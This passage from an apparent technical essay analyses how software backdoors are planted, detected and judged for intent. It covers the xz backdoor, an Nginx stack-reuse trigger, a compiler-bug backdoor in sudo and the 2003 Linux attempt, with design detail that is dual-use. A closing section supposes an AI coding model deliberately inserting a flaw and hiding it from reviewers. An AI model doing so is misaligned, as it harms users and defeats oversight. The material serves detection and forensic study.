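For the measured rates, this predicts about 126 such inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of them. About half of the faults they found occurred in more than one program. They had suspected this would happen, because people who work separately still tend to make the same mistakes, "for example, incorrect treatment of boundary conditions". Version B's length check is such a mistake. Supporters of multi-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

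Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They obtained 48 working programs from five agent systems, written in Python, Rust and Pascal. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometric error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

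Changing the programming language often did not change which inputs caused failures. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The experiment used one specification, parts of which are ambiguous, and one program per combination of agent, model and language.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 224 programming-contest problems and twelve language models, though not the largest available. If two programs fail independently, one failing F1 of T tests and the other F2, the expected number of shared failures is F1 × F2 / T. For two programs that each fail 5 of 20 tests, that is 1.25. On ordinary inputs, 65.9 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases,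 such as the largest permitted input, 71.8 per cent did. Programs from the same model shared the most failures, and programs from stronger models shared fewer with those from other models. A tester who has a language model write the second implementation should therefore use a different model from the one that wrote the first.

Shared failures do less harm to a search for flaws than to a system in which several programs vote on the answer, because a tester needs only one disagreement, while a vote fails whenever most of the programs are wrong. In Knight and Leveson's data, one program from Virginia failed 2,297 tests and one from California failed 936, but only 325 tests failed in both, so comparing the two would still have exposed faults in each. A comparison is useless only when both programs fail on the same inputs with the same wrong answers, which may be true of many of the 81 pairs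 that Ron and colleagues found.

Some planted backdoors benefit more than others from mistakes shared between implementations. No independent programmer will happen to write Version A's four secret bytes, but the author of a second parser could well allow 32 characters, especially if the specification is vague about the closing zero. Both programs would then accept the name, but they would still handle the password differently unless the second program also stored its flag directly after the name.

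All these tests depend on somebody finding an input that triggers the backdoor. If both programs run in the live system, the attacker supplies that input. Knight and Leveson mention the Airbus A310, in which two programs control the wing flaps and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. Muehlboeck and Henzinger propose a general tool for such comparisons, called *differential monitoring*, and report low overheads in a preliminary version. A login server could pass each message to two parsers and ask for a password whenever either of them requires one. Neither version of the backdoor would then work, even if no tester had sent the right name. The same arrangement could block a trigger that requires the attacker's digital signature, provided the payload only changes the parser's answer and cannot take over the program that compares the two answers.

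## Backdoors that mix the two forms

After the xz backdoor was discovered in March 2024, Aitel noticed that even technical experts wondered why anyone would plant a backdoor instead of many bugdoors. Bugdoors are easy to add, and every serious hacking group he knew of had experimented with them. But the attacker has to hope that no fuzzer or rival hacker finds the flaw. If one does, the attacker loses access, even if a good excuse protects them from blame.

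A bugdoor also endangers everyone else who runs the software, because its author cannot guarantee that criminals won't use it. A trigger that requires a digital signature comes close to such a guarantee. If the signature covers the identity of the target, someone who records an attack on one server cannot replay it against another.

In return, the attacker gives up deniability. Maintainers who find an overflow usually fix it without investigating further, and its author may keep his place in the project. A hidden signature check that leads to a command shell has no innocent explanation, so finding one also makes everything else its author contributed suspect. Bauer, Cuoq and Regehr describe the same trade-off for source-code backdoors in *Deniable Backdoors Using Compiler Bugs*. The more deniable and unremarkable the code is, the less control its author has over who can use the backdoor and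 when. An attacker can reduce the trade-off by combining an explicit check with something that looks like a mistake.

### The xz backdoor

The compression software xz includes liblzma, a library that many Linux programs load. OpenSSH, whose server program sshd lets administrators log in to remote machines, does not use liblzma itself. But Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other distributions had modified sshd to report to systemd, the program that starts services, through a library that loads liblzma. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) notes that distributions without that modification, such as Arch Linux, did not have this link.

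Lasse Collin had maintained xz for years without pay. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a contributor called Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, began sending him useful improvements in 2021. In 2022, other accounts complained that Collin worked too slowly. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, many people now believe that somebody created these accounts to push him into accepting a second maintainer. By December, Jia Tan was merging changes alone.

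In late February 2024, Jia Tan added two files to xz's test data, one of them named `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz`, and released version 5.6.0. Together the files held a script and the compiled backdoor. Decompression software needs damaged files for its tests, so unreadable contents would not surprise a reviewer. Jia Tan also put a modified build file in the release archives but not in the public repository. When a distribution built its package from an archive, the build file extracted the script, which linked the backdoor into liblzma.

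The backdoor relied on IFUNC, a feature of the GNU compiler tools that lets a library contain several versions of a function, each suited to a different processor. A small *resolver* function chooses one as the program starts. Compression software has good reason to use IFUNC, and a contributor called Hans Jansen had supplied the patches that added it to xz in 2023. The backdoor replaced two of xz's resolvers, so its code ran inside sshd before the system made the table of function addresses read-only. It then changed the table's entry for `RSA_public_decrypt`, which sshd calls during key-based logins, to point to its own code.

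From then on, the backdoor examined these logins. If the client's certificate carried a command signed with the attacker's private key, the backdoor ran the command with root privileges before the client had logged in. The signature also covered the server's public key, so each signature worked on only one server, and no fuzzer could guess one.

LWN says any claim about who was behind Jia Tan is speculation, though it considers a state-supported effort plausible. *XZ Utils Backdoor* notes that nobody has seen the code the attacker planned to run, and LWN thought the backdoor had probably been found before anyone used it.

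### The request to OSS-Fuzz

Several of the changes that prepared for the xz backdoor had plausible innocent explanations, though the backdoor itself had none. In March 2023, Jia Tan became the primary contact for xz at OSS-Fuzz, with Collin's approval, and so received its bug reports. After merging the IFUNC patches, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to build xz without IFUNC, because it was incompatible with the fuzzing builds. An automatic check labelled the request as ready to merge because it came from a listed contact who had contributed to xz, and OSS-Fuzz quickly accepted it. OSS-Fuzz continued to fuzz the rest of xz.

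The motive is less certain. In *Update on the distro-backdoor-scanner effort*, Bachmeyer (2024) suspected that the attackers used IFUNC as a covert flag. The script did not insert the backdoor into builds without IFUNC, so the request ensured that OSS-Fuzz would test a clean program. Bachmeyer also wondered whether the backdoor needed IFUNC, because another compiler feature might have let it start just as early.

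The compatibility problem seems to have been real, though. A few weeks before the backdoor became public, James (2024), in *workaround USE=pgo build failure*, had to exempt xz's IFUNC resolvers from the code that one kind of Gentoo Linux build adds to a program to measure its performance. Fuzzers and sanitizers add code to programs in much the same way.

The request was probably not needed to hide the finished backdoor from OSS-Fuzz either. Collin wrote in *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024) that the code activating the hidden files was never in the repository, where OSS-Fuzz normally gets its source. The script also stopped unless the build used the GCC compiler and produced a Debian or RPM package, whereas OSS-Fuzz uses Clang and makes no packages. Jia Tan may have made the request before settling on these precautions, or may have wanted an extra one. The request could also have been an ordinary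 fix.

Fuzzing would probably not have exposed the backdoor even if the build had contained it, because the backdoor became active only in a program started as `/usr/sbin/sshd`. A fuzzing harness for a compression library runs under another name.

### A full stop in a build file

Another change by Jia Tan looked like a typing error. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program give up rights it does not need, such as access to most files, so that an attacker who takes over the program can do less damage. To find out whether a computer supports Landlock, the build system CMake compiles a short test program. If the compilation fails, CMake assumes that the feature is missing. In version 5.6.1, the test program included these lines:

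```c
#include <sys/prctl.h>
.
void my_sandbox(void)
```

A full stop on its own line is a syntax error in C, so the test failed on every computer. The day after the backdoor became public on a mailing list, sjw (2024) explained in the same thread that when the test failed, CMake would build xz without the Landlock sandbox and give no warning, unless the person building it had explicitly required the sandbox.

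The commit message gave a sensible reason for the change. The old test only looked for a particular file, and some systems have that file but lack the system calls that Landlock needs. Velvindron (2024) reported in the same thread that Collin described the check as "sabotaged" when he removed the full stop on 30 March.

Jia Tan added the full stop, and it disabled the sandbox. The inference that this was deliberate rests on everything else Jia Tan did, because an honest programmer could have made the same slip. It is also hard to see how an attacker would benefit, since the sandbox confines the xz command-line tool and the backdoor ran inside sshd. The error affected only CMake builds of 5.6.1, and sjw knew of no distribution that used CMake for xz. In 2021, the same account replaced a safe printing function in another project, libarchive, with a less safe one. Lins and colleagues could not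 say whether that change was related to the backdoor.

Fuzzers and sanitizers would not have reported the missing sandbox, because xz works normally without it. Comparing the CMake and Autotools builds of 5.6.1 could have revealed it. The Autotools build did not have the error, so on a computer that supports Landlock, only that build would make Landlock's system calls. Lily would probably have missed the change between the CMake builds of 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Every run of the 5.6.1 build lacks those calls, so Lily would treat their absence as normal.

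### Valgrind errors and slow logins

The first warnings came from Valgrind, a tool that runs a compiled program and reports invalid use of memory. The backdoor assumed a particular stack layout, and in some configurations the layout was different, which caused Valgrind errors and crashes. Jia Tan discussed "fixes" on several mailing lists and worked around the errors in version 5.6.1. Fedora had turned off IFUNC in its package because of the errors, which also disabled the backdoor, and turned it back on with the new version. Valgrind had detected a side effect of the backdoor, but people took the report for an ordinary bug.

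Freund (2024), a developer who did not consider himself a security researcher, discovered the backdoor and reported it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He had noticed Valgrind errors and SSH logins that used a lot of processor time on a pre-release version of Debian. With the new liblzma installed, a failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. The backdoor caused this delay by searching through tables in memory whenever sshd started, even if nobody sent the secret signature.

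When Freund first started sshd by hand, the delay disappeared. The backdoor stayed inactive if the environment variable TERM was set, as it normally is in a terminal window, or if it detected certain debugging tools. These checks would have misled a tester who tried the program only once, but they also let Freund compare two runs that should have been almost identical. On an older computer, `sshd -h`, which does not start the server, took about half a second with a nearly empty environment and a hundredth of a second with TERM set. Freund then recorded both runs with a processor-tracing tool to see where they diverged.

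This was a manual metamorphic test that compared running times. An automated version could have flagged the difference without the attacker's key. ROSA and Lily compare the kinds of system call a program makes, not its running time, and searching through memory need not involve any system calls. Both tools would also have had to test sshd as a distribution installs it, with liblzma loaded.

Comparing source files could also have revealed the backdoor. The modified build file was in the release archive but missing from the repository. Release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, though, so a reviewer would have had to check each one. Jia Tan had made only a few changes to a genuine file from another project, including raising its version number from 3 to 30. Comparing the two files would have shown the added lines immediately.

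### A secret username before a flawed check

Thomas and Francillon describe a backdoor that combines the two forms in its trigger. A login program compares the username with the word "bugdoor". If they match, the program uses a password check that contains a buffer overflow, which an attacker can exploit with a suitable password to reach the payload. The program uses a safe password check for every other username.

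Ordinary users never reach the faulty check, however long their passwords are, so they won't cause a crash and report it, which is a risk for the attacker with the plain overflow. The secret name also keeps a fuzzer from reaching the check if the fuzzer has to guess the name.

A fuzzer that copies values from comparisons gets past the username almost immediately and can then fuzz the password. If the check uses the 80-byte block from Thomas and Francillon's simpler example, any password of 73 or more characters overflows it, and AddressSanitizer reports the fault. If the flaw were instead a logical error in the check, the tester would need a metamorphic oracle, such as the rule that a wrong password should fail whatever the username.

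The explicit comparison also makes it harder to claim that the bug was an accident. Thomas and Francillon treat a trigger that combines such a check with a bug as a sign of intent, but not proof. An attacker could make the branch look more natural by having it run the faulty code for old versions of a protocol instead of for a secret name, since many programs keep old code for old clients. But anyone who tests the old protocol can then find the flaw.

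A signature check with a legitimate purpose might give an attacker the advantages of both forms. Suppose a device accepts configuration files only if its manufacturer has signed them, and the code that reads the signed files contains a planted overflow. The signature check stops fuzzers and rivals from reaching the overflow, which looks like a mistake. A tester can still find the overflow by removing the check before fuzzing.

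### Uninitialized variables in Nginx

Andriesse and Bos (2014), in *Instruction-Level Steganography for Covert Trigger-Based Malware*, built a backdoor for the web server Nginx whose source contains no secret value. It relies on how C functions reuse stack space. A function stores its local variables on the stack and releases the space when it returns. The next function may reuse that space, and any variable it does not set will then contain whatever the previous function left there.

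In simplified form, the two functions look like this:

```c
int parse_header(...) {
    unsigned char badc;                /* first invalid character */
    unsigned long hash;                /* number computed from the header */
    ...
}

void finish_request(request *r, int rc) {
    unsigned char have_err;            /* lands where badc was */
    void (*err_handler)(request *);    /* lands where hash was */

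    if (r->err_handler) {              /* never true */
        have_err = 1;
        err_handler = r->err_handler;
    }
    ...
    if (rc == BAD_REQUEST && have_err == 1 && err_handler)
        err_handler(r);
}
```

The second function appears to set both variables, but the condition for doing so is never true. To open the backdoor, the attacker sends a header line containing only "Hthnb" and a byte with the value 1. Nginx computes a hash of the name, and Andriesse and Bos chose the name so that the hash equals the memory address of their hidden code. That byte is invalid in a header, so the parser stores it in `badc` and rejects the request. When `finish_request` runs, `have_err` contains 1 and `err_handler` contains the address. The program jumps there and opens a command shell on port 1797.

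In the real program, the two functions are in separate files and several hundred lines long, so a reviewer could easily miss the connection. The hidden code is even harder to find because x86 instructions vary in length, and a jump into the middle of one makes the processor read different instructions from the same bytes. A tool that lists the program's code shows only harmless arithmetic and jumps.

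The backdoor is easier to detect by running the program. Andriesse and Bos admit that fuzzing with header bytes of value 1 can detect it. Almost any header name other than the correct one, followed by that byte, produces a hash that is not a valid code address, so Nginx crashes when it jumps there. The crash conflicts with their own requirement that a wrong trigger must not crash the program, and it lets an ordinary fuzzer find the bug without a sanitizer.

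MemorySanitizer should catch this without the special byte, because any malformed header makes the last condition test `have_err` before the program sets it. The test build has to preserve the fault, though. An optimizing compiler may remove the test of an uninitialized variable, and a different stack layout may break the overlap, just as a different layout disturbed the xz backdoor under Valgrind.

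Finding the bug does not reveal the payload. According to Andriesse and Bos, an analyst who does not know the trigger cannot prove that somebody planted the bug. Thomas and Francillon agree that the trigger is deniable, but say that the payload, if found, is arguably intentional. The payload exists only in the compiled program, so the attacker must control that program as well as the source. If the build is exactly reproducible, anyone can compile the published source and find the extra code by comparing the result with the distributed program.

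### Correct source and a faulty compiler

Bauer and colleagues went further and left the source code correct. Their target was sudo, which checks a list of authorized users before it lets someone run commands as root. Their backdoor works only if someone compiles sudo with version 3.3 of the Clang compiler, which had a bug in how it simplified certain arithmetic. According to the bug report, a program compiled with that version got `5 % (3 * x) + 2` wrong when `x` was 1. The result should be 4, because dividing 5 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2.

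The original code skips a list entry that does not match the user. Under the pretext of improving sudo's debugging messages, Bauer and colleagues added a second condition:

```c
if (no_match) continue;                  /* original */

if (level_ok && no_match) {              /* changed */
    log_message("no match");
    continue;
}
```

Here `level_ok` stands for a comparison that uses the faulty arithmetic inside two nested macros. Under the rules of C, the comparison is always true, so both versions do the same thing. Bauer and colleagues confirmed this with a formal verification tool. Clang 3.3 makes the comparison false, so the compiled program does not skip the entry and treats a user who is not on the list as if he were.

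The altered sudo compiled without warnings and passed all its tests. Even a reviewer who objected to the change's style could not point to an error. Bauer and colleagues hoped that a reviewer would reject such a needlessly complicated change, but thought that a patient attacker who submitted similar changes to many projects would sometimes succeed.

This backdoor is highly deniable but not at all exclusive, because it gives root access to any user whom sudo should refuse, with no secret input. If sudo is built with the right compiler, a single test that runs it as an unauthorized user would therefore detect the backdoor. ROSA might do worse than this test, because the successful commands of unauthorized users could contaminate its first phase.

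If the source is compiled with anything other than Clang 3.3, even a newer Clang, a sanitizer build contains no fault, and a test that compares the old source with the new finds no difference. A differential test can instead compile the same source with two compilers and compare the resulting programs, as McKeeman did to find compiler bugs. This exposes the backdoor if one of the compilers is Clang 3.3 and the inputs include an unauthorized user. Bauer and colleagues also suggest using a compiler that has been proved correct, or checking mathematically that the compiler translated this particular program correctly, though they say the second method is still a research problem.

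If nobody runs such a test while Clang 3.3 is in use, the backdoor disappears when people move to newer compilers. Its author need not remove anything from sudo and can keep contributing to other projects with their reputation intact.

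## What the code and its history say about intent

When a fuzzer and a sanitizer expose Version B, the tester learns that a 32-character name clears `must_auth` and finds the line responsible. The tester can usually find out who wrote that line from the project's history. This evidence doesn't show whether the author meant the line to clear `must_auth`, which a maintainer needs to know before deciding whether to check the author's other contributions.

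### Four views of a program

Thomas and Francillon classify a hidden way into a system by which of four state machines contain it: the one the developer intended, the one that runs, the one users expect, and the one an analyst reconstructs.

| | Developer's | Actual | Expected | Reverse-engineered, once found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary privileged access | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Intentional backdoor | yes | yes | no | yes |
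| Deniable backdoor | cannot tell | yes | no | yes |
| Accidental vulnerability | no | yes | no | yes |

The last two rows differ only in the developer's machine, which exists in the developer's mind. Fuzzers, sanitizers and differential tests run the actual machine. A tester can check it against part of the expected machine by writing a rule, for example that a wrong password must fail, but no test can check it against the developer's machine. Thomas and Francillon conclude that a deniable backdoor is technically indistinguishable from an accidental vulnerability.

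The choice between the two labels depends on what the investigator knows. A flaw counts as accidental if there is no evidence of intent, "technical, or otherwise". If an email turned up in which Version B's programmer offered to sell the 32-character trick, the flaw would move up a row in the table, even though the program had not changed.

In their scheme, a backdoor is intentional if it has an explicit transition from trigger to payload. They therefore classify none of their eleven real backdoors as deniable and want the people who built them held accountable. This result follows directly from the definition, and some of the eleven show its limits. A Western Digital storage device treated anyone whose browser sent a cookie with `isAdmin` set to 1 as an administrator. Somebody wrote that comparison on purpose, but it could have been either a planned backdoor or the work of a programmer who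 naively trusted what browsers send.

A manufacturer may also ship a supplier's software without knowing that it contains a backdoor. Only the supplier then understands the access to be part of the system, so an investigator has to decide whose intent matters.

### Intent, consent and access

Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposes a test based on what the manufacturer told the computer's owner. A mechanism is a backdoor only if it subverts the purpose the manufacturer disclosed (intent), runs without the owner's consent (consent), and is controlled by somebody the owner does not know about (access).

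The access requirement excludes much harmful software. The MyDoom worm deceived its victims and ran without their consent, but Zdziarski does not count it as a backdoor because nobody could control the versions he considered once they were released. He does count Code Red II, which let a remote attacker take control. He also excludes access that is disclosed to the user. If a telephone's manual said that the government could listen in, he would call the telephone a surveillance tool, which he considers worse than a backdoor.

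Zdziarski's hardest case is Apple's file relay, a service that ran on millions of iPhones and other devices. On iOS 7 and earlier, it let a paired computer copy data without the password that protected backups. Users did not know about it and could not turn it off, so Zdziarski considers the questions of consent and access settled. Apple said the service collected diagnostic information. Zdziarski accepts that people can argue either that it was a deliberate way for Apple's engineers to get around the encryption or that it was a badly designed diagnostic tool.

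Version A meets all three requirements. For Version B, that depends on whether the parser was designed to subvert its stated purpose, which is what the investigator wanted to find out. Zdziarski accepts that a manufacturer might leave a mechanism vulnerable on purpose, but says this is "difficult to demonstrate in practice".

### From a finding to a probability

An investigator who cannot prove intent can still estimate how likely it is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes this form for odds:

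```
odds of malice after the finding = odds of malice before * likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = share of malicious changes with this feature
                   / share of honest changes with this feature
```

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project receives a million changes, of which 100 are malicious and 999,900 are honest. Suppose also that testers find a flaw in 1 of 2 malicious changes and 1 of 100 honest ones. They will then have found flaws in 50 malicious changes and 9,999 honest ones. If they know only that a change has a flaw, the probability that it is malicious is 50 in 10,049, or about 0.5 per cent.

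Now suppose they find a check for a secret credential in half of malicious changes but in only one in a million honest ones. They will have 50 malicious changes and about one honest one, so the probability of malice is about 98 per cent. The figures for malicious changes are the same in both examples, so the difference in probability comes entirely from how often honest programmers write such code.

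The results also depend heavily on the other assumptions:

| Share of changes that are malicious | Flaw (ratio 50) | Secret check, in 1 of 1,000,000 honest changes (ratio 500,000) | Secret check, in 1 of 10,000 honest changes (ratio 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 99.98% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 98% | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 33% | 0.5% |

The last column might suit a manufacturer whose engineers often build in test accounts. If few saboteurs work on such a manufacturer's product, a secret check in it was most likely added for an honest reason.

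Nobody knows which row is right. Kokkonis and colleagues (2026) write that known attempts on widely used projects were "stopped only by luck and manual review". If so, other attempts have probably succeeded unnoticed, and the number of known cases is only a lower limit on the total.

How testers found a flaw can also change the ratio. A saboteur can run the free sanitizers before submitting a change, so suppose AddressSanitizer reports a flaw in only 1 in 50 malicious changes, compared with 1 in 100 honest ones. The ratio is then 2, and in a project where 1 change in 10,000 is malicious, such a report raises the probability of malice only to 0.02 per cent. Now suppose 1 in 2 malicious changes and 1 in 1,000 honest ones contain a flaw that all the usual tools miss. The ratio is then 500, and finding such a flaw raises the probability to about 5 per cent. A flaw that took unusual effort to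 find is therefore a reason to look more closely at its author, although it is still probably a mistake.

Investigators have difficulty measuring how often honest changes contain a particular flaw. They cannot make a programmer write the same function a thousand times and count the mistakes, but they can do this with an AI model.

### Explicit checks with innocent explanations

Kokkonis and colleagues give forgotten debug access as an example of an unintentional backdoor. An engineer adds a fixed login to test a device, and nobody removes it before the product ships. According to Thomas and Francillon, manufacturers explain many backdoors as forgotten debug access or as a way to update a device's settings without asking the user.

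Two of the eleven backdoors have names that fit such explanations. A router made by Quanta opened a root shell after it received the text "HELODBG", which looks like a greeting to a debugger. Sony cameras started a remote login service after a request with the right secret values to a page called `prima-factory.cgi`, a name that suggests factory testing. The intent behind a third backdoor is harder to judge. A D-Link router skipped authentication if the browser identified itself by a long string that contains "edit by 04882 joel backdoor" spelled backwards. The programmer evidently considered it a backdoor, but a joke in a test function could look the same. All three products gave strangers access, and a manufacturer can be responsible for that even if nobody meant harm.

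Some explicit checks are harmless. STRINGER's developers reported three sets of credentials as backdoors, but Kokkonis and colleagues left one of them, from a TRENDnet device, out of their benchmark as a false positive. A comparison with a fixed password is a backdoor only if a match gives someone rights they should not have. A tool that looks for comparisons cannot determine this, so a person has to trace what the code does after a match.

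In Version A, the effect is clear, and the choice of secret also suggests intent. A programmer who wants a test login picks something easy to type, such as "debug". Four unprintable bytes are inconvenient for testing, but they make it very unlikely that a customer will hit the trigger by accident.

### The 2003 attempt on the Linux kernel

How a change got into the code can show that an apparent slip was deliberate. In 2003, the master copy of the Linux kernel was in BitKeeper, and a server offered an automatic copy in an older system, CVS, for developers who preferred not to use BitKeeper. On 5 November, McVoy told the kernel mailing list in *BK2CVS problem* (2003) that somebody had changed the CVS copy directly. McVoy's company, BitMover, compared the copy with the original every night, and the comparison had flagged one file. Genuine entries in the file's history ended with a pointer to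 the matching change in BitKeeper, but the three newest entries had no pointer.

When another developer asked out of curiosity what had changed, McVoy posted two new lines in the function `wait4`, which a program calls to wait for another to finish. They are the first two here, and the third was already in the file:

```c
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
        retval = -EINVAL;
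retval = -ECHILD;
```

Until others on the list pointed it out, McVoy himself had missed the single `=`, which makes the caller root.

Typing `=` for `==` is a common slip in C, so on its own it is weak evidence of intent. But if the author had meant `==`, the first two lines would set an error code when root used these options, and the third line would immediately overwrite it, as Chad Kitching noted on the list the same day. The corrected code would do nothing, so it is hard to see why an honest programmer would have added it. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) also describes the change as clearly intentional, because `wait4` does not need the user's identity.

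One participant thought the parentheses around the assignment were there to avoid a compiler warning. They are weaker evidence of intent than this suggests. A reader of Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) replied to a similar claim that the line would not compile without them, and that many programmers would also put parentheses around a comparison.

The record of the change was stronger evidence of intent. It listed David Miller, a well-known kernel developer, as the author, but he denied making the change. The server also showed signs of an attempted break-in. Another reader of Freedom to Tinker suggested that a tired developer with direct access might have skipped the approval process. But changes to the CVS copy were never transferred back to the master, so an honest developer would have gained nothing by editing the copy. An attacker could hope that somebody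 working from the copy would pass the lines on in a patch. Linus Torvalds saw no way for the lines to get from the copy into an official release, though another developer, Theodore Ts'o, thought a distribution that used the copy might have shipped them.

In the invented example, a flaw alone gave a 0.5 per cent probability of malice. Suppose half of malicious flawed changes arrive without approval, but only 1 in 1,000 honest flawed ones do. A lack of approval then multiplies the odds of malice by 500 and raises the probability to 71 per cent. Miller's denial and the fact that the corrected code would be pointless would raise it further. However, the missing pointer and the change's absence from BitKeeper should count as one piece of evidence, because anybody who edits the copy directly, for whatever reason, produces both.

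Freedom to Tinker says the change was definitely an attempt to insert a backdoor, but that probably no one will ever learn who was behind it.

### Planted patches from Minnesota

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux developers deliberately flawed patches that the researchers called *hypocrite commits*. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, by Wu and Lu, describes the project. The researchers sent the patches under false identities, according to a report by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board that Machek (2021) quotes in *Re*, a reply on the kernel mailing list.

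At least one reviewer took the sender for an honest beginner. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) recalled from the board's report that this reviewer had spent time trying to mentor the sender. The wider community learned of the deception because the researchers disclosed it. When a summary of their paper caused protests, Wu and Lu explained in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (2020) that they had wanted to improve the security of the patching process. Another LWN reader thought similar patches would most likely never be spotted if the sender kept quiet.

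Thomas and Francillon's classes do not fit this case well. Thomas and Francillon reserve "intentional backdoor" for explicit transitions, so a planted flaw remains "deniable" even after its author has admitted it. The researchers in this case also intended the flaws but did not want access to anybody's computer, so intent to plant a flaw does not imply intent to use it.

In April 2021, more patches arrived from the university. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, took them for another attempt at deception and banned the university's contributions. One LWN reader described the patches as written in good faith but so poor that nobody could tell them from patches written in bad faith. If that reader is right, Kroah-Hartman mistook inexperience for sabotage, the reverse of the reviewer's mistake in 2020.

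His suspicion was reasonable, but it covered too many people. A maintainer who learns that one group has planted flaws should raise the starting probability for that group. If it rises to 1 in 100, the table above gives a 34 per cent chance that a flawed patch is deliberate, so about two in three flawed patches would still be honest mistakes. The ban notice nevertheless attributed "bad faith" to commits from the university's addresses in general. Kees Cook, a member of the board, later agreed that it should have separated malicious changes from valid fixes, in an exchange that Machek quotes in a second message.

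The board then had to re-examine 435 commits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Early in this work, it said the vast majority seemed to be in good faith (Corbet, 2021, *A statement on the UMN mess*). It found that none of the deliberately faulty code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. Ts'o explained in the LWN discussion that the reviewers kept the valid commits and reverted or repaired the rest.

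Reviewers could tell from the code whether a patch was correct, but the researchers' own account helped establish which patches belonged to the experiment. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the team confirmed that the board's findings were comprehensive except for one missing email address, and apologized for an "inappropriately designed" project.

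### Apple's "goto fail"

Apple's "goto fail" bug, which became public in February 2014, had no such resolution. It was in the code with which iPhones and Macs check that a secure website is genuine:

```c
if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.update(&hashCtx, &signedParams)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.final(&hashCtx, &hashOut)) != 0)
    goto fail;
```

The first `goto fail` belongs to the `if` above it. The second is indented to match, but C ignores indentation, so it runs even when the `if` condition is false. It then skips the step that verifies the server's signature, while `err` still contains 0, the code for success. Anyone who could intercept the connection could therefore pose as the website.

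The repeated line causes no memory error, so AddressSanitizer would not report it. A test server that sent a wrong signature would have exposed the bug at once, and a compiler warning about unreachable code could have pointed to it, but neither would have shown how the second line got there. A programmer can easily duplicate a line while pasting text or merging two versions of a file, but the result is also about as good as a saboteur could get by repeating one line.

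In the Linux case, anybody could inspect the history of the file. Apple published the source code of its releases without the record of individual changes, so outsiders could not see who had added the line, what explanation they gave or what review it received. Nobody has publicly shown that the line was added deliberately. Under Thomas and Francillon's definitions, it is therefore an accidental vulnerability, because that label requires only that there is no evidence of intent.

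### Reason, gain, repetition and concealment

An investigator with access to the history can try the input that opens the backdoor on each stored version of the program to find the first one that accepts it. For Version B, the 32-character name would lead the investigator to the change from `>=` to `>`. Thomas and Francillon suggest asking whether there was a legitimate reason for such a change, and add that an analyst without the source can still compare successive compiled versions.

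If version B's parser had the wrong check from the start, the author probably miscounted. If the error appeared when somebody rewrote the whole parser, a slip is still likely. It would be much more suspicious if somebody had changed only that check, from correct to wrong, and described the change as "fix spacing", because the description would hide what the change did.

Who gains from a flaw is usually weaker evidence of intent, because any attacker can exploit an ordinary overflow. It is stronger evidence when only one person can benefit, as with a trigger that requires a private key. Thomas and Francillon also see an indication of intent in code that only raises privileges and never runs in normal use.

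An investigator has to judge repeated flaws against the number of changes the programmer made. Suppose an honest programmer introduces a flaw in 1 of 100 changes. In 100 changes, he has about one chance in four of introducing two or more, so a second flaw means little. His chance of introducing five or more in 20 changes is roughly one in 730,000. But a careless programmer who errs in one change out of five would introduce four flaws in 20 changes on average, so many flaws suggest either malice or carelessness. The investigator can distinguish the two by looking at what the flaws do. A careless programmer's mistakes will also break features and crash the program, while a saboteur's should mostly weaken security.

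Concealment is often the strongest evidence of intent, because honest contributors seldom have a reason for it. Examples are a forged author name, a change that avoids review, or a program hidden in a test file. The full stop that disabled xz's sandbox looks deliberate mainly because the same account had hidden so much else. A pseudonym alone means little, since many honest open-source developers use one. The name in a version log can also belong to someone the attacker impersonated, as Miller's did. Developers in the 2003 discussion therefore asked for digital signatures on every change.

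## Judging intent when the author is an AI model

Suppose a project's history shows that an AI coding model changed Version B's length check from `>=` to `>`. An investigator can read any written record the model left of its reasoning and give it the same task several hundred more times. But the investigator won't have some of the evidence available for a human author, such as colleagues' accounts of their character or payments to their bank account.

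### What "on purpose" can mean for a model

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a *chain of thought* or reasoning trace, before they answer. If the model wrote in its trace for Version B that a 32-character name would clear `must_auth`, and that the reviewer must not notice, most people would say it planted the flaw on purpose.

A model can also produce a flaw selectively without stating a plan. Suppose it writes the faulty check in 17 per cent of its answers when the prompt mentions a particular customer, and in 6 per cent otherwise. If the difference persists over many trials, the flaw depends on the context, much as it would if somebody were targeting that customer.

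The flaw may instead be a side effect of training that serves no goal. A model that has learned from many programs with off-by-one errors will repeat some of them for any customer. But side effects can also depend on context. If the training text contains negative descriptions of a group of people, the model may do worse work whenever a prompt mentions them. A flaw that consistently appears in certain contexts is therefore not necessarily planned.

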